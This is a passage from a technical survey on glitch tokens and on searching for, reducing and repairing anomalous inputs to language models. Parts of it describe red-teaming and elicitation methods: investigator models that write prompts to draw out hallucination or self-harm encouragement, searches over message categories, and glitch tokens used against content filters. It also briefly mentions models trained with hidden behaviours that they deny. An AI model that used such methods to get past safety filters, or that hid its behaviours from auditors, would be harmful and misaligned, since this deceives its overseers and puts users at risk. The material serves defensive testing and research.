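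Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that leave the model undecided. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a token and already contains the beginning of the answer, up to the opening quotation mark, so the next token should be the one requested. They measure indecision by the entropy of the model's prediction:

$$H(t) = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if the model gives one token all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. To avoid running the model on every entry, GlitchMiner computes the gradient of the entropy at the current token *c* and uses it to estimate the entropy of nearby tokens:

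$$H(t) \approx H(c) + \nabla H(c) \cdot (x_t - x_c)$$

This straight-line estimate is reliable only over short distances, so the tool considers only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, then continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. It labels a token a glitch only if the model fails to copy it under three different prompts.

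Across ten models, an average of 980 of GlitchMiner's first 2,000 candidates were glitch tokens, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method and 83 for GlitchHunter. GlitchMiner found far more than Land and Bartolo's method in Llama 2 (532 against 186) but slightly fewer in Qwen2.5 (1,839 against 1,893). Wu and colleagues describe the older method as ranking tokens by vector length. Land and Bartolo use cosine distance for models with tied embeddings, which include the two Gemma models tested, so if Wu and colleagues used length for those two, they put the older method at a disadvantage there.

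Entropy can also miss glitch tokens, because a model can be confidently wrong. If it answers " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute" at 95 percent probability and gives the remaining 5 percent to one other word, the entropy is only 0.2 nats, compared with 2.3 for ten equally likely answers. Wu and colleagues found higher average entropy for glitch tokens in every model they tested, but many individual glitch tokens could still have low entropy.

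*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents GlitchQuiz, which tests each token in more ways instead of shortening the search. It asks the model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. Li and colleagues introduced these tasks, and GlitchQuiz adds more wordings of them. Its developers report that it detects glitch tokens better than earlier tools. The GlitchPatch study, by many of the same researchers, ran the three tasks on every vocabulary entry of ten models, which takes 384,768 replies for each Llama 3.1 model.

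| Method | How it chooses tokens to test | Reported cost | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Ranks all entries by their vectors | Prompts for 2% of entries | 92% recall on OLMo |
| GlitchHunter | Samples clusters of similar vectors | 41–124 minutes, against 237–644 for every entry | 99% precision, 63% recall |
| GlitchProber | Classifies tokens by the model's internal activity | 43–141 minutes, against 620–3,575 for every entry | 100% precision, 64% recall |
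| GlitchMiner | Follows the gradient towards higher entropy | Prompts for a chosen number of candidates | 980 glitch tokens in the first 2,000 candidates |
| GlitchQuiz | Tests every entry | Three replies per entry in the GlitchPatch study | Sets the definition itself, so recall does not apply |

The slowest complete test in these studies took about two and a half days on two graphics processors, and a developer has to run it only once per version of a model. For a finished model, that is usually better than a shortcut that misses a third of the failures. Ranking tokens by their vectors makes more sense for comparing dozens of models or checking repeatedly during training. It also indicates whether a failing token was under-trained, which repetition prompts cannot do.

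### Testing a closed model

All the shortcuts above need the model's vectors, internal activity or gradients, which companies do not provide for closed models. A complete test by prompting is still possible if the tokeniser is public. Testing a vocabulary of 201,088 entries would use about 8 million tokens, at about 40 tokens for each request and reply together. Willison records the simplest prompt, which someone used on DeepSeek's models. The system prompt is an instruction to repeat the requested string and nothing else, and the user's message contains the string in quotation marks.

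A tester with a smaller budget can start with tokens that failed in an open model with the same tokeniser. Land and Bartolo did this in 2024 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose vocabulary several open models had reused. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of these tokens, and sometimes could not distinguish its incorrect copy from the original.

Testers can also find candidates by searching the vocabulary for long tokens contained in even longer ones. These contained tokens are often leftovers of byte-pair encoding. In the published tokeniser for Claude 2, Land and Bartolo found "CandidateFaciNum", which is part of "iCandidateFaciNum". Some tokens of this kind caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which apparently had a new tokeniser.

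The strings a model fails to repeat can give clues about its tokeniser when the developer has not published it. Mistral's closed "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This was consistent with evidence from a leaked early version, which suggested that Mistral had built the model on Llama 2.

The request needs careful wording. Land and Bartolo list the candidates as passwords in Python code and ask the model to put each on its own line, unchanged. They sometimes add a short label before the candidate, because models often drop a space that follows an opening quotation mark, even with ordinary tokens.

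Adding text around a suspect token can change how the tokeniser splits it. For example, GPT-4's vocabulary contains "$PostalCodesNL", with the dollar sign, but a space in front of it makes the tokeniser split the string differently. A tester should therefore run the finished prompt through the tokeniser and check that the suspect token still appears in the output.

A tester who sees only the model's reply can check whether it copied the token correctly, but often can't see how probable the correct token was. Filters and other software around the model can also change the result. An unusually long reply may indicate a glitch token. Li and colleagues found that replies to prompts with glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for prompts with normal tokens.

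Glitch tokens from models with other tokenisers may also be worth trying. Tang, Qi and colleagues report that some also caused unsafe behaviour in other model families and in commercial systems. A different tokeniser would usually split these strings into several tokens, so under-training of a single token is unlikely to explain all such failures.

### Why the estimates differ by a factor of 40

Land and Bartolo's typical result was 0.1 to 1 percent of a vocabulary, far below the 11.9 to 19.5 percent that Tang and colleagues flagged in the GlitchPatch study. Neither group made an obvious mistake. Both tested a small Llama model with the same 128,256-entry vocabulary, and comparing their results for it with one from Wu and colleagues shows where the difference arises.

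| What counts as a failure | Model | Entries | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on repetition, spelling or counting | Llama 3.1 8B | 22,026 | 17.2% |
| Wrong on repetition or spelling | Llama 3.1 8B | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Wrong on repetition | Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Wrong on all three repetition prompts (only 2,000 candidates tested) | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,164 | at least 0.9% |
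| Probability below 1% on all three prompts (only 2,540 candidates tested) | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.4% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 21,470 entries. About a quarter of these are tokens that fail only the counting task, and slightly less than a quarter are tokens that the model can repeat but not spell. The other half of the difference remains even when both groups test only repetition.

Much of that half probably comes from the number of chances a token gets. The GlitchPatch test gives it one, Wu and colleagues' test gives it three, and Land and Bartolo's gives it nine and requires a probability of only 1 percent. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 20 percent at best, while another token gets 50 percent. The first token would fail Wu and colleagues' test but pass Land and Bartolo's.

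The count of 1,164 is well below the true total under the definition used. GlitchMiner found 568 glitch tokens among its first 1,000 candidates and 596 among the next 1,000, so the search stopped with many still to be found.

Land and Bartolo's 2 percent cut-off probably matters much less here. If it missed the same share of tokens as in OLMo, the full count for Llama 3 would be about 600. Land and Bartolo also leave out partial characters and unreachable tokens, whereas Tang and colleagues test every entry. But Jang and colleagues counted fewer than 3,000 partial-character tokens in each vocabulary they examined, including Llama 3's, so these tokens can explain only a minority of the 11,733 repetition failures.

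The wording of the prompt can affect the count more than the number of tasks does. Li and colleagues counted a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks, but they gave the model worked examples and the beginning of the answer. Llama 2 failed on about 2,300 of its 32,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model with one task, a plain request to repeat the token, and it failed on 6,425. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 glitch tokens in their test of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

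Some of these failures have little to do with whether the model learned the token. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4, nearly half of the glitch tokens they found consisted only of punctuation and other symbols. Such strings are hard to quote clearly, particularly if they contain quotation marks. Li and colleagues also counted a refusal to repeat an offensive word as a glitch.

The frequency of the flagged tokens is stronger evidence that most of them are not under-trained. A token that hardly appeared in training would be very unlikely to turn up often in ordinary conversations. Li and colleagues found that flagged tokens made up, on average, more than 2 percent of the text in three large collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. In Vicuna, a model based on Llama, about 5 percent of the vocabulary was flagged, and those tokens accounted for 3.7 to 6.7 percent of the text, so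 they were roughly as common as the average token. The flagged tokens included ordinary words, such as the German "wurden" ("were"), which one Llama 2 model repeated as "werden".

The counting task is the hardest to defend as a test of glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues argue that failures reflect particular tokens more than a general weakness at counting, because at least 80 percent of every vocabulary passes. But a general weakness would not affect all tokens equally, since a model that counts poorly will usually manage "the" and fail on a string of 15 letters. A fairer test would compare each suspected glitch token with well-trained tokens of the same length. Tang and colleagues do show that their ranking of repair tools stays the same without the counting task.

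The broad definition still identifies many tokens that cause failures in practical tasks. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 flagged tokens from each of five models and used them in questions about named things, passages to copy exactly, and code identifiers to complete. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7 percent of the tokens. Results for unflagged tokens on the same tasks would show how much of this failure rate is due to the tokens rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

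The evidence fits a small group of severely under-trained tokens and a much larger group that the model handles unreliably. For Llama 3's vocabulary, 0.4 percent is a reasonable lower estimate of the first group. The 17 percent figure is the share of entries on which one model made at least one mistake with one set of prompts. Better prompts or a more capable model would lower it.

### Choosing a definition

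A developer who wants to improve a tokeniser or find a fault in the training data needs to know which tokens are under-trained. Vector indicators followed by Land and Bartolo's strict prompts suit this purpose, since the tokens they confirm are unlikely to have failed just because a prompt was awkward.

For a product that has to copy names, codes or file paths, exact repetition is the more relevant test, whatever the cause of a failure. The tester should use the product's real system prompt and settings, and try several wordings. Tokens that fail under every wording are the most urgent to repair, but those that fail under only one still deserve attention if users are likely to write something similar.

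The test should include spelling and counting if users will ask for them, for example in a language-learning app. Their results should go in separate columns, so that poor counting does not inflate the number of tokens the model appears unable to read.

To compare models fairly, testers need to use the same tasks, prompts and scoring rules for each, and to treat partial characters and reserved entries the same way. Even then, the share of a vocabulary that fails is a poor guide to how often users will meet a failure, because some entries are millions of times more common than others.

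Someone defending a content filter has reason to start with the broadest list of flagged tokens, since an attacker needs only one that works. The next step is to test each token in the kinds of message the filter must catch, because a token the model cannot spell may have no effect on the filter.

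## Searching for anomalous inputs beyond single tokens

If testing every token in Llama 3.1's vocabulary took an hour, testing all 16 billion ordered pairs at the same speed would take over 14 years. A tester therefore needs something to guide the search for faulty combinations and situations.

A theory about what causes failures can guide the search. Jang and colleagues suspected that tokens containing part of a character would fail next to unfamiliar neighbours. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 such tokens, which form only about 71,000 pairs that a user could produce by typing. The vocabulary has more entries than that, so a tester could try every pair. But this approach finds only the failures that the theory predicts. A theory about partial characters would not, for example, lead a tester to send Claude Opus 5 three dashes.

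### Optimising an input for a chosen output

Rumbelow and Watkins came across glitch tokens while developing a way to generate prompts. They took the idea from work on image classifiers, in which a researcher starts with a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the classifier's score for a label such as "goldfish". The result doesn't look like a photograph, but it gives some idea of what the classifier has learned. If the image shows only water, the classifier probably labels any picture of water as a goldfish.

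For a language model, the tester chooses an output *y* and looks for the input *x* that makes it most probable:

$$\max_x \sum_j \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

The gradient of this sum shows how to improve the input, but computing it requires access to the model's parameters. Text can't change gradually, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so Rumbelow and Watkins instead adjusted the input embeddings, which can. Most points in embedding space don't correspond to any token, so they also had to keep the embeddings close to those of real tokens. Replacing each embedding with the nearest real token can destroy the effect, so the tester should always test the final text.

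The method reliably found prompts that produced the chosen output. But it searches for the most effective input rather than a realistic one, so many of its results are strings that nobody would send. The tester also has to choose the output in advance, and in early 2023 nobody looking for strange behaviour would have thought to search for inputs that produce "distribute".

### Fuzzing and neuron coverage

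Fuzzing, an older technique for finding bugs in ordinary programs, runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an altered input if it makes the program run lines of code that earlier inputs didn't reach, and then alters that input further. This works well because a bug in a line of code can't cause a failure until the program runs that line.

A neural network runs almost the same code for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore counts neurons, the network's basic computing units, instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold *t*:

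$$\text{NC} = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

*N* is the set of neurons, *T* is the set of test inputs, and out(*n*, *x*) is the activity of neuron *n* on input *x*, scaled to the range 0 to 1. If a test activates four of six neurons above 0 but only one above 0.75, coverage is 67 percent at a threshold of 0 and 17 percent at a threshold of 0.75.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepXplore, which alters inputs to make several networks built for the same task disagree and, at the same time, to activate new neurons. If two networks classify the same image differently, at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the image. TensorFuzz, a 2018 tool, instead keeps inputs whose overall pattern of neuron activity is unlike that of any earlier input.

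Supporters of neuron coverage argued that ordinary tests leave much of a network unexamined. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7 to 83.6 percent of the neurons in the three networks DeepXplore's developers tested. But *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults were probably found by searching for inputs that fool the network, not by increasing coverage. Such inputs exist almost everywhere in the space that coverage measures divide up, so the search will find some whether or not coverage rises.

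In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether tests with higher coverage, meaning that they activate more of a network's neurons, find more faults. They took two standard methods for fooling networks, added a term that encouraged more neurons to activate, and generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks that classify images or steer cars. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the number of faults in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. They counted a slightly altered image as a fault if it fooled the network, so their results don't show how well coverage would find rare but natural inputs.

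Researchers have since tried coverage on language models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Transformer-based Language Models* (2026) describes a fuzzer that starts from 1,000 ordinary inputs and, because the models are so large, uses only the three coverage measures that need the least computation. The paper also includes a comparison with random mutation without coverage, which is needed to support any claim that coverage helps. The searches that have produced large collections of strange behaviour in language models instead use a score to guide them, based on how clearly each reply shows the behaviour.

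### Metamorphic testing

A tester also needs some way to recognise a failure without knowing the right answer. Metamorphic testing does this by comparing a model's answers to related inputs. For example, adding a space to a question should not normally change the answer. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define such a rule as

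$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_{\text{out}}(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to *x*. If the inputs are related in the stated way but the answers are not, the model fails the test. In one case, GPT-4 had to decide whether one statement followed from another. It answered "neutral" for one wording and "entailment", meaning that the statement did follow, for a paraphrase. At least one answer must be wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which.

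Cho and colleagues collected 191 rules from 44 papers. Many require a model to give the same answer after a small change to its input, such as a typo, a synonym or an added space. Others require a different answer, for example after adding a negation. The researchers tried 36 of the rules on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests, and the models failed 18 percent of them on average.

When they checked 937 of these failures by hand, however, only about 60 percent were real faults. Many rules hold only approximately. Under one of the 191, the answer should stay the same after the tester removes sentences from the text, but a missing sentence can easily change the correct answer. Tests with known answers found more faults overall, though the metamorphic tests caught some that the others missed.

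Metamorphic tests are easy to run because they need only unlabelled text and the model's outputs, so they also work on closed models. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool that automates them. Adding a space is particularly useful for finding glitch tokens, because it often changes how the tokeniser splits a string. The model that handled "fort awesome" correctly but not "fortawesome" would have failed this test.

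The main weakness is that the test misses errors the model makes consistently. If a model always reads " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", rewording the rest of the question won't reveal the error. Random variation can also look like a fault. Cho and colleagues found that this variation mattered little in their tasks, but Claude Opus 5's replies to a message of three dashes varied widely. For open-ended replies, a tester should first send the same message several times to see how much the replies differ.

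*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes a more targeted version. The method estimates which word influenced the model's answer most, then removes that word or replaces it with a weaker one. This avoids testing words the model barely uses. But an influential word is often important to the meaning, so a changed answer may be correct. The method therefore checks that each altered input keeps the original meaning.

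### Models that search for another model's odd behaviour

Metamorphic tests need existing inputs to alter, but a second language model can write new ones. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained "investigator" models to write prompts that produce a chosen behaviour in another model. They trained the investigators first on examples and then by reinforcing successful prompts, and used another method to keep the prompts varied. The investigators succeeded 85 percent of the time when the target behaviour was hallucination, or stating false things as fact.

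This kind of training stalls when the behaviour is very rare. Suppose a prompt produces it once in 100,000 replies. An investigator that samples 100 replies will almost always score zero, even if its next prompt is ten times more likely to produce the behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed a solution in its 2025 work on surfacing pathological behaviours. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the lab samples replies from a separate "proposal" model and uses them to calculate a lower bound on the target model's tendency to show the behaviour.

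A standard inequality shows how such a bound can work. Let *s*(*y*) be a positive score for how clearly reply *y* shows the behaviour, *p* the target model's probability for that reply, and *q* the proposal model's. Then

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[s(y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log s(y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose the proposal model always writes the same bad reply, which scores 1. The right-hand side is then the logarithm of the probability that the target model gives that reply. If this probability is one in a million after prompt A and one in a thousand after prompt B, the investigator can tell that B is better. Sampling 100 replies to each prompt would probably show no difference. The bound may be far too low, because the target model could show the behaviour in many other replies.

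Calculating this bound requires the probability of each reply, which companies often don't provide for closed models. Transluce used its method on open-weight models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the agents found that models sometimes encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

The largest collection so far is *WeirdChat* (2026), by Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues at Transluce. It contains over 1,300 patterns of behaviour from six open-weight models, with more than 175,000 transcripts. The researchers searched both by using the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour and by generating and testing prompts in bulk. They then grouped similar prompts and sampled many replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. Some behaviours appeared in 1 percent of replies and others almost every time.

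A search can also find inputs that score highly only because the scoring is wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and at first it counted "applying ice to skin" as a harmful recommendation. People had to review what the search found and correct the judge's instructions over several rounds. Without this review, the results may consist largely of the judge's errors.

A realistic-looking prompt may trigger bad behaviour only in its exact wording. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for categories of messages, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." One model proposes categories, and another writes varied messages for each. The target model replies, and a scoring model rates how badly each reply breaks a chosen rule. The category's score is the average of these ratings.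 A filter gives low scores to messages that directly ask for the bad behaviour.

Rahn and colleagues tried two ways to improve the categories. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes them. The second collects the messages with the worst replies, asks a language model what they have in common, and writes new messages from that description. Across seven models and 12 rules, both methods found categories with worse rule violations than random sampling found with the same number of messages. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was much more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity if someone asked for a timeline of future technology in Chinese and wanted it as a list. The researchers suspect that the models learned accidental associations between a message's format and the kind of reply to give, because their post-training data came from separate datasets.

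Some automated tools, such as Anthropic's Bloom, generate scenarios without optimising them. Bloom takes a description of a behaviour and reports the share of conversations in which that behaviour scores at least 7 out of 10. *BLOOM-WILT* argues that such tools are inefficient at finding rare, spontaneous behaviour because they don't optimise their scenarios to elicit it.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's odd behaviours, so it is hard to know what any of these searches miss. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) address this by training 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it denies when asked, so they can check whether an investigator finds the right one. The results may not fully apply to behaviours that arise by accident, which could be easier or harder to find.

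### Adaptive stress testing

For cars and aircraft, a tester can search in a simulator. A failure there often takes a whole sequence of events, such as a gust of wind followed by a sensor error and a late turn by another pilot. Random simulation rarely produces the right sequence. Searching for any collision at all isn't much use either, because another driver can always swerve into a car's path at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely sequence that ends in failure:

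$$\max_{x_0, \ldots, x_T} \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the sequence ends in a failure}$$

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is a disturbance at time *t*, such as wind or another driver's action, and *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the simulation at that time. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If one crash requires three sensor errors, each with a probability of 1 in 50, the sequence has a probability of 1 in 125,000. The search would rank this crash above one that requires a single one-in-a-million gust.

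The method treats the search as a game, with the disturbances as moves. It builds a tree of possible sequences and runs more simulations on the branches that have scored best so far. It doesn't need access to the system's internals, and one version only needs to control the simulator's random numbers. But the tester must have a simulator and a reasonable model of how likely each disturbance is.

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, to look for near misses between two or three aircraft. They also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side to find cases where only the new system failed. A developer could compare two versions of a language model in the same way. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the method to driving.

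Koren and Corso (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other failure. A search provides this limit only if it finds the most likely failure, which isn't guaranteed in a limited time. The limit also applies to each failure separately, not to the total probability of failure. A million different sequences with a probability of one in a billion each would add up to one in a thousand.

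Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search tends to find unavoidable crashes and to keep finding the same kind of crash. They found a wider range of failures by adding knowledge about driving to the search.

### Reducing an input to its trigger

A search often returns a long input, only part of which causes the failure. The tester can find that part by removing pieces one at a time and checking whether the failure still occurs. For example, Rumbelow and Watkins noticed a stray quotation mark in one of their prompts, and when they removed it, the model's reply was much less strange.

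In an example from WeirdChat, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. The prompt had two statements describing the situation and two requests, with tags marking the "scenario" and the "task". The counts below are invented to show the procedure. The tester sends each version with a piece removed 20 times, and decides beforehand to leave that piece out if at least 8 replies are still in Russian.

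| Piece removed | Russian replies out of 20 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | Starting point |
| Request to discuss virtue ethics | 13 | Leave out |
| Statement that the reader must decide | 15 | Leave out |
| Statement about the lifeboat | 2 | Put back |
| Request for a utilitarian analysis | 0 | Put back |
| Tags | 6 | Put back |

The remaining prompt consists of the lifeboat statement, the utilitarian request and the tags. The tester can repeat the process on smaller pieces, such as single phrases. The model still sometimes replied in Russian without the tags, but they seem to make the fault more common. The smallest trigger therefore depends on how often the tester requires the fault to occur.

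The removals are worth repeating in a different order. If either of two sentences is enough to cause the fault, removing the first has no effect, but the second is then essential. The tester could wrongly conclude that the first never mattered. The tester should also run the final version again, because the counts that guided the choices may have been high by luck.

Removing text can change how the tokeniser splits the rest, so the tester should check the tokens after each removal. The tester should also reduce the system prompt this way, since it is part of the input. Once the trigger is small, the tester can replace the lifeboat with another moral dilemma, or the tags with ordinary headings, to find out how general the fault is.

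### Any failure or likely failures

These methods differ in how realistic their inputs are. Optimising embeddings can produce text that no person would write, while searching over categories is meant to find messages that real users might send. Rahn and colleagues argue that fixed test sets are too weak to find rare failures and that optimising single prompts is too narrow.

Realism matters most when a developer has limited time for repairs. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day. A prompt that always fails but occurs once in a trillion messages would cause about one failure every three years. A category of prompts that makes up one message in 10,000 and fails 1 percent of the time would cause 1,000 failures a day. A search for the worst-scoring input could still rank the rare prompt above the more common category.

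Failures are also worth finding however unlikely the input. Attackers choose inputs deliberately, so an input's rarity in ordinary use is no protection. Some failures are serious enough to matter even if they are very rare. An artificial input can expose a wider problem that also affects realistic inputs. An input that nobody used to send can suddenly become common, as three dashes did once people started sharing Claude's replies.

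Realism is also hard to judge. Rahn and colleagues trained their generators on public collections of real conversations, which may contain few examples of new uses. Schwettmann notes that finding situations that trigger a behaviour doesn't show how likely those situations are in real use, and suggests measuring that likelihood on real user data or building realistic simulated users. A tester with access to past conversations can isolate what triggers a failure in an artificial input, then search for real messages that contain the same trigger.

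## Repairing known failures and testing the repair

A developer can keep a glitch token out of the vocabulary before training, change how a trained model processes it, or change the input the model receives. The first option is the cleanest, but it comes too late for a model already in use. The other two work on existing models, though they can make a model fail on inputs it used to handle correctly.

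### Before training

The most useful way to prevent under-trained tokens is probably to train the tokeniser on the same data as the model, cleaned in the same way. Land and Bartolo attribute many under-trained tokens to differences between the tokeniser's training data and the model's, as in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokeniser.

Matching data doesn't prevent the leftover fragments of byte-pair encoding. Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, remove these while building the vocabulary. After merging two tokens *a* and *b*, their program, Picky BPE, works out what share of each token's occurrences the merge has used up. For *b* this is

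$$\text{IoS}(b) = \frac{\text{occurrences of the pair } ab}{\text{occurrences of } b}$$

If the share reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, the program drops the token. In the earlier "jozi" example, "joz" came before "i" all ten times, so its share is 1 and Picky BPE would drop it. Merging "th" with "e" uses up only 7 of the 11 occurrences of "th", so "th" stays. A dropped token can return if it later becomes frequent enough.

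In an English–German vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a threshold of 0.9 removed 160 tokens and a threshold of 0.6 removed 805. Translation quality stayed about the same, and the encoded text became slightly shorter. Chizhov and colleagues trained only translation models because they lacked the computing power to test large language models.

*Pruned BPE* (Shao, 2026) keeps all the merges but removes the fragments from the model's vocabulary. More frequently used tokens take their places. The tokeniser can still use "vironment" to build "environment", but if "vironment" is left over at the end, the tokeniser splits it into smaller tokens. At the same vocabulary size, the encoded text is about 0.3 percent shorter. This improves efficiency, but we can't infer from it whether a model would fail less often.

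Neither method would have removed " SolidGoldMagikarp". It is a complete string that was probably frequent in the tokeniser's training text, so a method that counts only that text will treat it like a common word. Developers could catch such strings by running the finished tokeniser on the model's training text and looking for entries that rarely occur.

A model can also read bytes directly instead of using a learned vocabulary. There are only 256 byte values, so a username can't get its own entry. This makes the input longer, since "Infrastructure" takes 14 bytes but can be a single token. Rare combinations and situations would remain, because a username is still an unusual sequence of bytes.

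### Inside a finished model

The obvious repair is to train the model on the task it fails, but this can badly damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 3,000 examples of repeating a token. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3 to 22.9 percent, no better than guessing among four options. The share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 12.9 to 0.9 percent. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) fine-tuned the same model on its glitch tokens, and its MMLU score fell by only about 4 points, so the damage depends heavily on how the developer trains the model.

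GlitchProber, the tool by Zhang and colleagues that also detects glitch tokens, corrects the model's internal activity as it runs, without changing its parameters. In Llama 2, it works on layers 19 to 28. It first finds which neurons are active for more than 99 percent of a sample of normal tokens, and which are inactive for the whole sample. When a glitch token appears, it adds a fixed amount to the activity of the usually active neurons and divides the activity of the usually inactive ones by a fixed factor.

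The two adjustments repaired 50 percent of glitch tokens on average in five models, ranging from 38 percent in Mistral to 63 percent in Llama 2. They are the same for every glitch token in a model, so they can't add information about which token the model is reading, and can help only if the model already has enough information to identify it.

GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced together with GlitchQuiz, changes the token's embedding. It mixes the embedding with those of up to ten nearby normal tokens in various proportions, and keeps a mixture only if the model behaves correctly with it. The edited model runs as fast as before. However, if the model uses the same embeddings for input and output, the edit also changes the token's score as a possible output, which can affect other replies.

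GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component, called an adapter, to some of the model's weight matrices. For a matrix *W*, the repaired version is

$$W' = W + \lambda \, \frac{\alpha}{r} AB$$

*A* and *B* are two thin matrices, *r* is their shared inner dimension, and α sets the strength of the correction. Fan and colleagues set *r* to 4, so correcting a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, which has about 45 million numbers, takes only about 60,000 new ones. The gate λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token. Otherwise it is 0, and the model is exactly the original.

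Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner repaired 87 percent of glitch tokens on average in the same five models. It slowed Llama 2 from 66 to 63 tokens per second, while their simple version of GlitchProber slowed it to 12.

The paper describes the method as lossless, but some benchmark scores changed. For example, Gemma 2B's score on school maths problems fell from 11.0 to 9.3 percent. Unless this was random variation between runs, some of the questions must have contained glitch tokens, which opened the gate. That is plausible because the paper classed 29,831 of Gemma's tokens as glitches, and flagged tokens are often common.

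The side effects also vary between models, so a developer can't assume that a repair that was harmless in one will be harmless in another. In the same comparison, GlitchProber reduced Yi-6B's maths score from 40.7 to 11.2 percent but slightly raised Qwen-7B's.

### Outside the model

The simplest repair outside the model is a filter that rejects or rewrites any message containing a known glitch string. This prevents the strange reply, but a programmer who asks about "fortawesome" still doesn't get an answer. Splitting the string into different tokens keeps the text intact and gives the model tokens it can process.

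A developer can do this by deleting the merge rule that forms the glitch token. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues tried this on the whole vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B. It fixed about 12,000 of the 29,451 glitch tokens (40.7 percent) but broke about 14,200 of the 218,869 normal tokens (6.5 percent), so the share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary rose from 11.86 to 12.74 percent. The normal tokens broke because many longer tokens depend on the deleted rules, as "Infrastructure" depends on the rule for "rastructure".

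Deleting more rules didn't solve the problem. Splitting each token one level further fixed 44.2 percent of glitch tokens, and splitting them another level fixed only 38.6 percent. Each further split also did more damage to normal tokens.

One way to protect the longer tokens, described in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025), is to remove only tokens that take part in no further merges. This would protect "Infrastructure", but it would also mean keeping "rastructure".

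LiteToken, Sun and colleagues' tool, keeps all the rules and splits a fragment only if it is left over at the end. It then tries to merge the pieces again. In their example, the original tokeniser split " corruptions" into " cor" and "ruptions", while LiteToken produced " corruption" and "s". Qwen3-8B's score on a standard reading test hardly changed, going from 0.833 to 0.829. However, LiteToken is meant for leftover fragments and doesn't test whether the model can handle each new split.

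GlitchPatch leaves the tokeniser unchanged and edits its output. It looks for known glitch tokens in the sequence of token numbers and replaces each with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text. The developer chooses these replacements in advance:

1. List the ways to spell the glitch token with normal tokens from anywhere in the vocabulary.
2. Rank them by how often the model fails on their individual tokens and neighbouring pairs, and keep the best eight.
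3. Discard any replacement that fails one of three checks, which cover repeating, spelling and counting characters.
4. Score the rest on 12 further prompts and choose the best.
5. Confirm the chosen replacement on four new prompts. If it fails any of them, keep the original token.

The score in step 4 is

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{broken}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

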